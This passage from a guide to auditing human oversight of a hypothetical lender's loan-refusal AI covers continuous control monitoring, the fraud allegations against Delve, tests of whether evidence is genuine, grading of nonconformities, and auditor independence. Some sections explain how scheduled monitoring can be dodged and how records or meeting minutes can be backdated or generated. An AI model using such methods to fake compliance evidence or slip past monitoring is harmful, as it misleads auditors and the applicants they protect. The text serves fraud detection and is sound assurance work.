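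Several of these arrangements would suit a test of AI oversight. The few people who know the dates of the lender's test cases already form a kind of control team, but the separate written accounts would be new. The reviewers and the assessor could each write down what they remember of the missed cases before the debriefing, because a reviewer who sees the right answer first may honestly but wrongly remember having had doubts about the file.

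DORA's testers can also get limited help from the control team if they are stuck, so that one strong defence doesn't leave the later ones untested. At the lender, reviewers might resolve every test malfunction themselves, so none reach the senior panel. The control team could then send a report straight to the panel. The assessor should record this result separately, because it shows only how the panel responds, not whether reports normally reach it.

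The rules on who runs the tests are also worth copying. Firms that use their own staff must hire outside testers for every third test, and the most significant banks must always use outside testers. The lender could have its internal auditors run two rounds and an outside assessor run the third. But it should test more often than every three years, because all six reviewers could leave between tests.

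### Evidence that software collects every day

Some companies use tools that connect to their systems and read the security settings on a schedule. Accountants interviewed in *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) acknowledge that these tools can replace dozens of screenshots with data taken directly from the client's systems. At the lender, a nightly reading would have shown the drop from 0.80 to 0.70 by the next morning, before most of the 6,000 affected applicants were refused.

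FedRAMP, the programme that assesses cloud services for US federal agencies, traditionally relied on long written descriptions of controls and yearly assessments. In March 2025 it announced FedRAMP 20x, which replaces much of the written material with "Key Security Indicators", short statements of what a secure service should achieve. Providers have to check their services against these indicators repeatedly, mostly by automated means.

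FedRAMP's rules for the pilot phases required providers to validate automated items at least every seven days for low-impact services and every three days for moderate-impact ones. Providers could validate processes that depend on people less often, but at least every three months. Assessors had to examine the process that produced a screenshot or exported setting rather than accept that evidence by itself.

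FedRAMP piloted 20x with low-impact services in 2025 and began a second pilot, for moderate-impact services, that November. At the time, it planned to open both levels more widely during 2026 and pilot high-impact services afterwards. The requirements have changed between phases, so an assessor who receives a 20x authorisation should check its date, impact level and the version of the rules that applied.

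Frequent readings can still miss changes. If the lender's tool reads the threshold at 2 a.m., an administrator could lower it at 9 a.m. and restore it at 6 p.m. every day without the tool recording a change. The tool also compares the setting with an expected value, and whoever lowers the threshold might change that value too. The assessor should therefore test the tool, for example by changing the threshold on a test copy and checking that the tool reports the change.

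Automated readings are least informative about people. A tool can record that a reviewer opened the payslips, but not whether the reviewer noticed that the model had misread them. A dashboard that shows every control in green may therefore contain no evidence about the detection rate.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and similar assessments. The company, founded in 2023, quickly reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). In March 2026, someone at a former client, writing as DeepDelver and working with people at other clients, accused Delve of fabricating evidence for its clients and writing their auditors' conclusions (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

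The allegations rely heavily on a leaked Delve spreadsheet with links to clients' reports, most of them drafts. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports and found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. Another sentence, with a grammatical mistake, appeared in 492. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* relays a related claim that 321 of 322 public web pages describing Delve clients' security listed identical controls.

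Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* says such overlap is expected because most compliance platforms let clients adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards. This could explain why the reports list the same controls, but it does much less to explain why the test results are identical.

According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak stated that the same four controls could not be tested, mostly because nothing had happened to trigger them. For example, the reports said that no client had lost a customer or made significant changes to key roles. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers during the period, the chance that all 259 did so would be about two in a million (0.95^259). The statement about customers was therefore almost certainly standard text, at least in the drafts.

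DeepDelver also alleges that the conclusions came before the evidence. Some drafts allegedly contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion before the client had provided a company description, diagram or signature. Delve also allegedly supplied ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

Delve denies fabricating evidence or issuing audit reports. It says that it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the customer to edit, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It describes the minutes as templates that customers must review and finalise.

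Delve's tone changed somewhat in April. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Kaushik offered customers free re-audits, and Delve removed some audit firms from its network and halted any automation that interacted with audit workflows. But Kaushik still said the anonymous posts mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots, and blamed a cyberattack for the leak.

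An attack would not make the documents false, and Kaushik calls the leaked file "our audit tracking spreadsheet". The main open question is whether auditors tested the controls and corrected the drafts before signing. DeepDelver compared one client's draft with the final report, found that only the auditor's digital signature differed, and says the same is true for the other clients. Neither of Delve's replies includes the auditors' working papers, which would show who ran each test, when, and what they found.

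### What has happened since

The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. One of Delve's founders described this as "parting ways", as The Tech reports.

The AICPA has responded to the wider problem without naming Delve. In February, before the allegations, it warned about template reports. In April, the Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) listed contract terms between auditors and software providers that could threaten an auditor's independence, such as terms that let the provider set the auditor's fee or deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence.

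A month later, the AICPA turned to peer review, in which accountants inspect other firms' work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal the problem. A reviewer who sees warning signs, such as an implausibly short timeline, may compare about five engagements led by different partners. Engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are "nonconforming", meaning they did not meet professional standards. The audit firm may then have to revise its quality management or pay an outsider to review its completed work. AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of relevant peer reviews from 1 June.

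Delve is also a defendant in a proposed class action in a federal court in Texas, which followed a data breach at the AI recruiting company Mercor. Attackers had tampered with LiteLLM, a software library that Mercor used. LiteLLM had obtained its SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications through Delve. In the complaint, amended on 5 April, the plaintiffs allege that those certifications relied on fabricated evidence (ComplianceHub, 2026). Mercor was not a Delve customer.

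No court had found any defendant liable when ComplianceHub described the case. In late May, Chio (2026) still called the allegations unproven in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. The complaint restates many of DeepDelver's claims, so it does not independently confirm them. The AICPA's guidance establishes what counts as a bad audit but makes no finding about Delve or its auditors.

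### Checking that evidence is genuine

Assessors can learn from the Delve dispute without deciding who is right. The lender might also present minutes of meetings that nobody attended, or certificates for training that nobody took. The best protection is to collect evidence at its source and to confirm important events with somebody who has no reason to help the lender.

| What the lender presents | Check at the source | Confirmation from elsewhere |
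|---|---|---|
| Training certificates for six reviewers | Records in the course software, including time spent | The training company's own attendance list |
| Minutes of the senior panel | The document's version history | Calendar entries, and separate interviews with two members |
| A report of a successful stop test | The decision log around the time of the test | The printing firm's record of letters that day |
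| A review entry dated 12 March | The time at which the database created the entry | A backup from early April |

The last row applies to the late review entries in the lender's log. An entry made on 12 March should appear in a backup from 1 April. If it is missing from that backup but present in December, somebody added it later or changed its date. The assessor should get the backup from the company that hosts it, if there is one, because an administrator who can edit the log may also be able to edit the lender's own copies. For outside confirmations, the assessor should find the contact details independently and ask for the reply directly, because a letter that arrives through the lender is much weaker evidence.

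An assessor can easily check for duplicated text by taking a year's minutes from the senior panel, removing the dates, names and standard headings, and having a program rank the remaining passages by similarity. Many organisations use a form, so identical questions are normal, but identical answers about different events need an explanation, especially if they share an unusual mistake. The assessor should also compare the answers with other records. If the minutes for all twelve months record that nobody reported a malfunction, but the support desk received three reports in that time, the minutes are wrong.

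This method mostly catches careless fabrication. A language model can write twelve convincing, differently worded sets of meeting minutes in about a minute, so varied wording is now weak evidence that the meetings took place.

The order of events is harder to fake consistently. A monthly oversight report finished on the 25th can't contain the full month's results. The assessor can check the version history for conclusions that appeared before the data they depend on. The same check applies to an outside assessor's work that the lender offers as evidence, because an opinion that predates the tests can't be based on them.

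IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) recommends picking 5 to 10 controls at random and checking that current evidence exists for each. If a fifth of a company's controls had no genuine evidence, a random sample of 5 would have about a 67% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 10 would have about an 89% chance, so the larger sample is worth doing.

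IANS also advises companies to get written confirmation that their auditors designed and ran their own tests. A dishonest auditor would sign that too, so the assessor should also ask for the working papers for one or two tests. Reading the whole report helps as well. DeepDelver describes a report in which the company claimed that the audit covered all five SOC 2 categories, although the listed tests covered only security.

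A reviewer can detect audit work that was never done by checking how many hours the audit took. The AICPA's *Reviewer Alert* (2026) lists engagement hours as a risk factor in SOC 2 work. At the lender, re-deciding 200 loan files took 60 hours. A report that one loan officer did the same work in two days would not be credible, because the officer would have had to work 30 hours a day.

Some of these signs will have innocent explanations. A secretary may have started from last month's minutes and forgotten to update a paragraph. But if the assessor establishes that somebody invented a record, the assessor can no longer rely on anything else from the same person or system without confirming it through another source. For example, if the administrator who exported the live settings also backdated review entries, the assessor has to have somebody else export those settings again.

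## Reaching and reporting a verdict

The hypothetical lender's reviewers signed and dated every review in a sample of 59, and in an announced test they caught 30 of 40 seeded errors. But the live threshold was wrong, 6,000 refusals skipped review, the probes confirmed the gap, and the daily records imply that reviewers catch at most about 12% of the wrongful refusals that reach them. The lender's managers could accurately cite the first two results and its critics the rest, but the assessor has to weigh them all to reach a verdict.

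### Why a pass cannot cancel a failure

Scoring the lender by the number of tests it passes would be misleading, because an assessor could raise the score by adding easy tests, and correct signatures don't make up for the review that the 6,000 applicants missed.

Before weighing two results against each other, the assessor should check whether they conflict. Here, all the results can be true. The signature sample came from the 24,000 logged reviews, so it contains no evidence about refusals missing from the log. The announced test shows what reviewers can do when they expect errors, while the records show what they did during the year.

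A good result can overturn a bad one only if it covers the same cases. For example, if the lender produced paper notes made at the time showing that reviewers had decided the 6,000 refusals, the assessor would have to withdraw the finding that nobody reviewed them.

The assessor can combine the remaining results by multiplying the share of errors that reached a reviewer by the share of those that the reviewers caught. If wrongful refusals were as common among the 6,000 as in the queue, at 4%, which the assessor has not tested, there would be 1,200 among the 30,000.

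| If reviewers performed all year as in | Reached a reviewer | Caught | Missed overall | Overall detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The announced test | 960 | 720 | 480 | 60% |
| The daily records | 960 | 48 at most | 1,152 at least | 4% at most |

The lender had agreed to let no more than 150 wrongful refusals through, so it fails on either row. It would still fail if only 1.7% of refusals were wrong, the lower end of the confidence interval, because about 200 would get through even at the test's 75% catch rate. The assessor can therefore reach a verdict without first explaining why the test and the records differ, although the lender needs that explanation to know what to repair.

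### The verdict on the lender's reviews

| Question | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the lender documented the reviews? | Mostly | The procedure gives the threshold and the right to override, but managers had to supply other details |
| Are they in place? | Partly | The lender has six reviewers and a queue, but the live threshold is 0.70 instead of 0.80 |
| Did they run as described? | No | 6,000 of 30,000 doubtful refusals had no review |
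| Do they catch errors? | No | Reviewers caught at most about 12% of the wrongful refusals that reached them |

If the lender wants a one-word verdict on its reviews, it should be "ineffective", because the reviews are meant to stop wrongful refusals and most got through. The stop function and the escalation route need their own four answers. Even if both work perfectly, they can't make up for poor reviews, because they protect applicants from different failures.

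### Grading the findings

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for bodies that certify management systems, defines two grades of nonconformity. A major one affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, and a minor one does not. Several minor nonconformities can together count as a major one if they concern the same requirement and indicate a systemic failure.

The missing reviews are a major nonconformity, because the lender intended a person to check every doubtful refusal and nobody checked a fifth of them. The 12 overrides without a written reason are a minor nonconformity by themselves, as long as the letters followed the reviewers' decisions. If the assessor also found missing names and late entries, the lender might have lost control of its review records altogether, which would be a major nonconformity.

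The assessor has to record each nonconformity against a specific requirement. The missing reviews clearly break the lender's own procedure. The low detection rate is a major nonconformity if the lender has formally adopted the 75% mark. Otherwise the assessor has no mark to grade it against, because neither the AI Act nor a finished European standard sets one.

The lender's procedure doesn't require anyone to review refusals with a confidence of 0.80 or above, so that gap is not a nonconformity against the procedure. The assessor can report it as an "opportunity for improvement". Certifiers may not use this label for a nonconformity.

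Certification auditors also may not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or recommend a specific solution. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want audit reports to recommend how to fix problems. The stricter rule suits certifiers because an auditor who designed a fix would later have to judge it. Internal assessors are usually more useful if they propose a fix, provided somebody else retests it.

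Experts disagree about how to grade nonconformities. European Accreditation's *Definition of nonconformity*, a question and answer from March 2018, describes a case raised by RvA, the Dutch body that checks certifiers. A company's management reviews had left out two topics that the quality standard ISO 9001 requires. The certifier graded this as a minor nonconformity because the quality department dealt with both topics in practice. The company added the topics to its template, and the certifier issued the certificate before the company had used the new method.

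RvA objected that the certifier had certified a company despite knowing that it did not meet every requirement. It wanted such nonconformities graded as major, so that the company would have to show that the repair worked before being certified. The reply defended the two grades and said that the choice between them depends on the context and the organisation's intended results. For AI oversight, RvA's caution is sensible whenever a repair depends on people changing their habits, because a new template is not evidence that they have changed them.

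### Repairing, retesting and refusing a certificate

The lender has to correct the failure and then deal with its cause. The correction includes restoring the threshold to 0.80 and reviewing the 6,000 refusals, which would take 1,800 hours at 18 minutes each, or about 257 working days for one person. If 4% of the refusals were wrong, about 240 applicants should have had a different answer.

The cause is harder to remove. Someone lowered the threshold to clear a backlog, and restoring it will add about 27 files a day to the queue. Without more reviewers or fewer doubtful cases, the backlog will probably return, along with the temptation to lower the threshold again.

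The assessor should tell the lender about the threshold problem before the final report. The certification standard requires the lead auditor to tell the client about any immediate and significant risk during the audit. If the assessor still needs to send probes with the threshold at 0.70, the lender can hold real letters in the affected range until someone has reviewed them.

The retest should use the methods that found the failure, since the lender would have passed a signature check both before and after the repair. To retest the routing, the assessor can check every doubtful refusal since the repair against the review log and send new probes between 0.70 and 0.80. Another announced test of the reviewers would prove little, because they reached 75% in the first one while the daily records were poor. The assessor needs to seed errors in live work and re-perform a new sample of decisions.

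The report should include every round of retesting. A team that really catches 65% of errors has about a 12% chance of catching at least 30 of 40 errors in one test. If it can try three times and report only the best result, the chance rises to 32%.

A certifier may issue a first certificate while minor nonconformities remain open, if it has accepted the client's plan for fixing them. It must first verify that any major nonconformity has been fixed. If it can't do so within six months of the main audit, it has to repeat that audit. The people who carried out the audit must not decide on the certificate. A certifier should refuse any certificate that covers the lender's reviews until the lender has fixed them.

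If the lender already had a certificate, a failure this serious would justify suspending it. ISO/IEC expects most suspensions to last no more than six months. After that, the lender regains the certificate or loses all or part of it. DNV's *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate* says the company may also start a suspension if a client does not respond adequately to nonconformities or its management system no longer reflects the current organisation.

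Removing only the failing part from a certificate can mislead customers. A certificate that covered the lender's model development and not its reviewers would be accurate, but few customers would notice the omission. Suspending a certificate doesn't stop the AI system, so the lender or its supervisor has to decide separately whether the system may keep refusing people.

### A model finding

A finding should give readers enough detail to see how far it applies. The example below covers the low detection rate. Its figures, dates, version number and account of the lender's reply are invented.

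> The assessor finds a major nonconformity with the lender's oversight policy, which requires reviewers to catch at least 75% of the wrongful refusals that reach them. From 1 January to 31 December 2025, using scoring model 4.2, six reviewers overrode 48 of 24,000 proposed refusals. A loan officer re-decided a random 200 of the 24,000 files without seeing the earlier decisions and judged 8 refusals wrong (4%; 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 7.7%). Even if all 48 overrides were right, reviewers caught about 5% of wrongful refusals, or about 12% if the true error rate was at the lower end of the interval. In an announced test in February 2026, they caught 30 of 40 seeded errors (75%; interval 59% to 87%). The lender supplied no evidence of errors corrected without an override. The assessor did not test approvals, refusals with a confidence of 0.80 or above, the accuracy of the 6,000 refusals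 that skipped review, or reviewers' response to unannounced errors.

Favourable findings need the same precision. The sample of 59 supports the conclusion that "reviewers signed and dated at least 95% of the logged reviews (95% confidence)", but not that "the review process operates effectively".

The lender should see the draft and have a chance to correct factual errors. If the lender still disagrees, the report should include its objection and the assessor's answer. A certifier's report must also explain any departures from the audit plan and state that the audit relied on samples.

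### When to test again

A verdict applies to the system and the people the assessor tested. Brundage and colleagues suggest basing the frequency of checks on how quickly each thing changes, with periodic reviews of governance, extra reviews after releases or incidents, and continuous monitoring of settings. They acknowledge that there is no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification. The lender and its assessor should agree on the triggers in advance, because a manager who has to pay for a retest will tend to see every change as small.

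| Trigger at the lender | What may have changed | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the model, or of a hosted model it uses | The kinds of errors and the confidence values | Run a fixed set of old applications, then re-perform new decisions and update the seeded errors |
| Two of the six reviewers leave, or their manager changes | Skill, and willingness to override | Seeded errors for new reviewers; separate interviews |
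| More than 138 new files a day for two weeks | Time per file, and pressure to skip reviews | Live settings, review times and seeded errors |
| Any change to the threshold, routing or time-out | Which cases reach a reviewer | Probes on both sides of the new limit |
| An upheld complaint about a wrongful refusal, or a failed stop | Possibly a weakness that no test covered | Follow that case and find the control that should have caught it |

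Six reviewers can handle 138 files, at 23 each. A small change to the oversight needs only a small retest. For example, a new reviewer doesn't require testing the stop function again.

Most of these triggers depend on the lender telling the assessor. Managers who didn't know that someone had lowered the threshold couldn't have reported it, so the software should notify the assessor automatically whenever a setting changes. Certifiers may also visit at short notice after a complaint or a change, if they have explained the conditions for such visits in advance. Some changes, such as reviewers losing interest, happen too gradually to trigger anything. A full test every year would help catch those.

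### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Under the certification standard, a certifier's income from its clients is a potential threat to its impartiality. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests how serious this threat can be.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions during three visits a year and report to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports.

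For Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, the researchers worked with the regulator and studied 473 plants over two years. They randomly assigned about half the plants to a system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements.
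- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits.
- From the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. They paid 24,000 rupees on average, well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs the most.

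Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported higher pollution in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the result. But the four changes were introduced together, so Duflo and colleagues can't tell how much each contributed. They expect the changes to depend on each other. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still pay an auditor on the side for a good report. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

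The Gujarat reports contained a warning sign that could also appear in AI assessments. In the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. One lender scoring exactly 75% against a 75% pass mark is unremarkable, but if most of an assessor's clients score just above their pass marks, somebody should repeat the tests.

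A lender can't create a central fund by itself, but its board can hire the assessor instead of leaving the choice to the head of lending. The board can also agree on a fee that doesn't depend on the verdict and have a second assessor repeat a random fifth of the work. Re-deciding 40 of the 200 loan files would take another 12 hours.

Auditors paid a fixed fee can still hope to be hired again, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI developers to avoid depending on any one client for much of their income. Other fields often set the limit at 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees, although the small number of frontier developers may make that unrealistic. Brundage and colleagues also call for research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend directly on the company they audit.

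### Competence and disagreement

An honest assessor can still run a bad test, especially without the training in psychology or human-computer interaction needed to test human reviewers. A certifier can add a technical expert to its team, as long as the expert works alongside an auditor and doesn't act as one. Before hiring an assessor, the lender can ask to see an example of an earlier test of human reviewers that the assessor ran. An assessor who reported the hit rate but not the false-alarm rate probably doesn't understand the method well enough.

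Two assessors can check the grading by grading the same findings separately and comparing their grades. High agreement may be partly due to chance. If each assessor called 80% of findings minor at random, they would agree on about 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so agreement on 14 of 20 findings, or 70%, would be barely better than chance. If the assessors still disagree on a grade after rereading its definition, the report should give both views.

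Accreditation bodies such as RvA assess the certifiers. They read finished files, and their staff may watch an audit in person. An observer can see whether the assessor asks for raw logs or accepts a monthly summary. But assessors who know somebody is watching will probably work more carefully, as the lender's reviewers did in the announced test. It would be better if accreditation bodies also repeated some tests without warning, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

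### What a small firm can reasonably do

The lender's main tests take about 160 hours: 60 to re-decide 200 files, 14 to read the overrides, 72 for the announced test and 15 for the probes. Preparing the seeded errors and writing the report take additional time. An assessor who offers to do everything in three days probably plans to omit most of this work.

A small firm needs almost as large a sample as a large one. To rule out a deviation rate above 5%, an assessor needs 59 of the lender's 24,000 logged reviews (0.25%), or about 56 of a small firm's 500 (11%). If the small firm accepts a limit of 10%, about 28 files are enough, and re-deciding them takes little more than a day. The report should then state the looser limit.

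Langer and colleagues worry that unclear requirements will discourage small businesses without a compliance department from using AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger ones. However, an applicant who is wrongly refused a loan suffers the same harm whatever the size of the lender.

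Predictable prices would help too. For medical devices, Mondaq's *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* describes rules requiring notified bodies to explain what a quotation covers and to warn the manufacturer before costs exceed the estimate by more than 10%. A small firm can ask for the same terms in its contract with an assessor.

A small firm can reasonably be expected to export its live settings every month, compare its refusals with its review log, and send a few probes close to the threshold. These checks might take a day or two in total and would have exposed the lender's worst problem. Testing with seeded errors takes much more work, so the provider or a trade association could prepare one set for many firms. The combined results would show how well people generally catch errors with that system, but not whether a particular firm's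 only reviewer catches them.

A firm with 500 doubtful refusals a year also has a simpler option. The reviewer can decide each case before seeing the model's proposal, which takes about 40 minutes a day. A colleague then settles the disagreements, and the firm gets a running count of the model's and the reviewer's errors, except those they both make.
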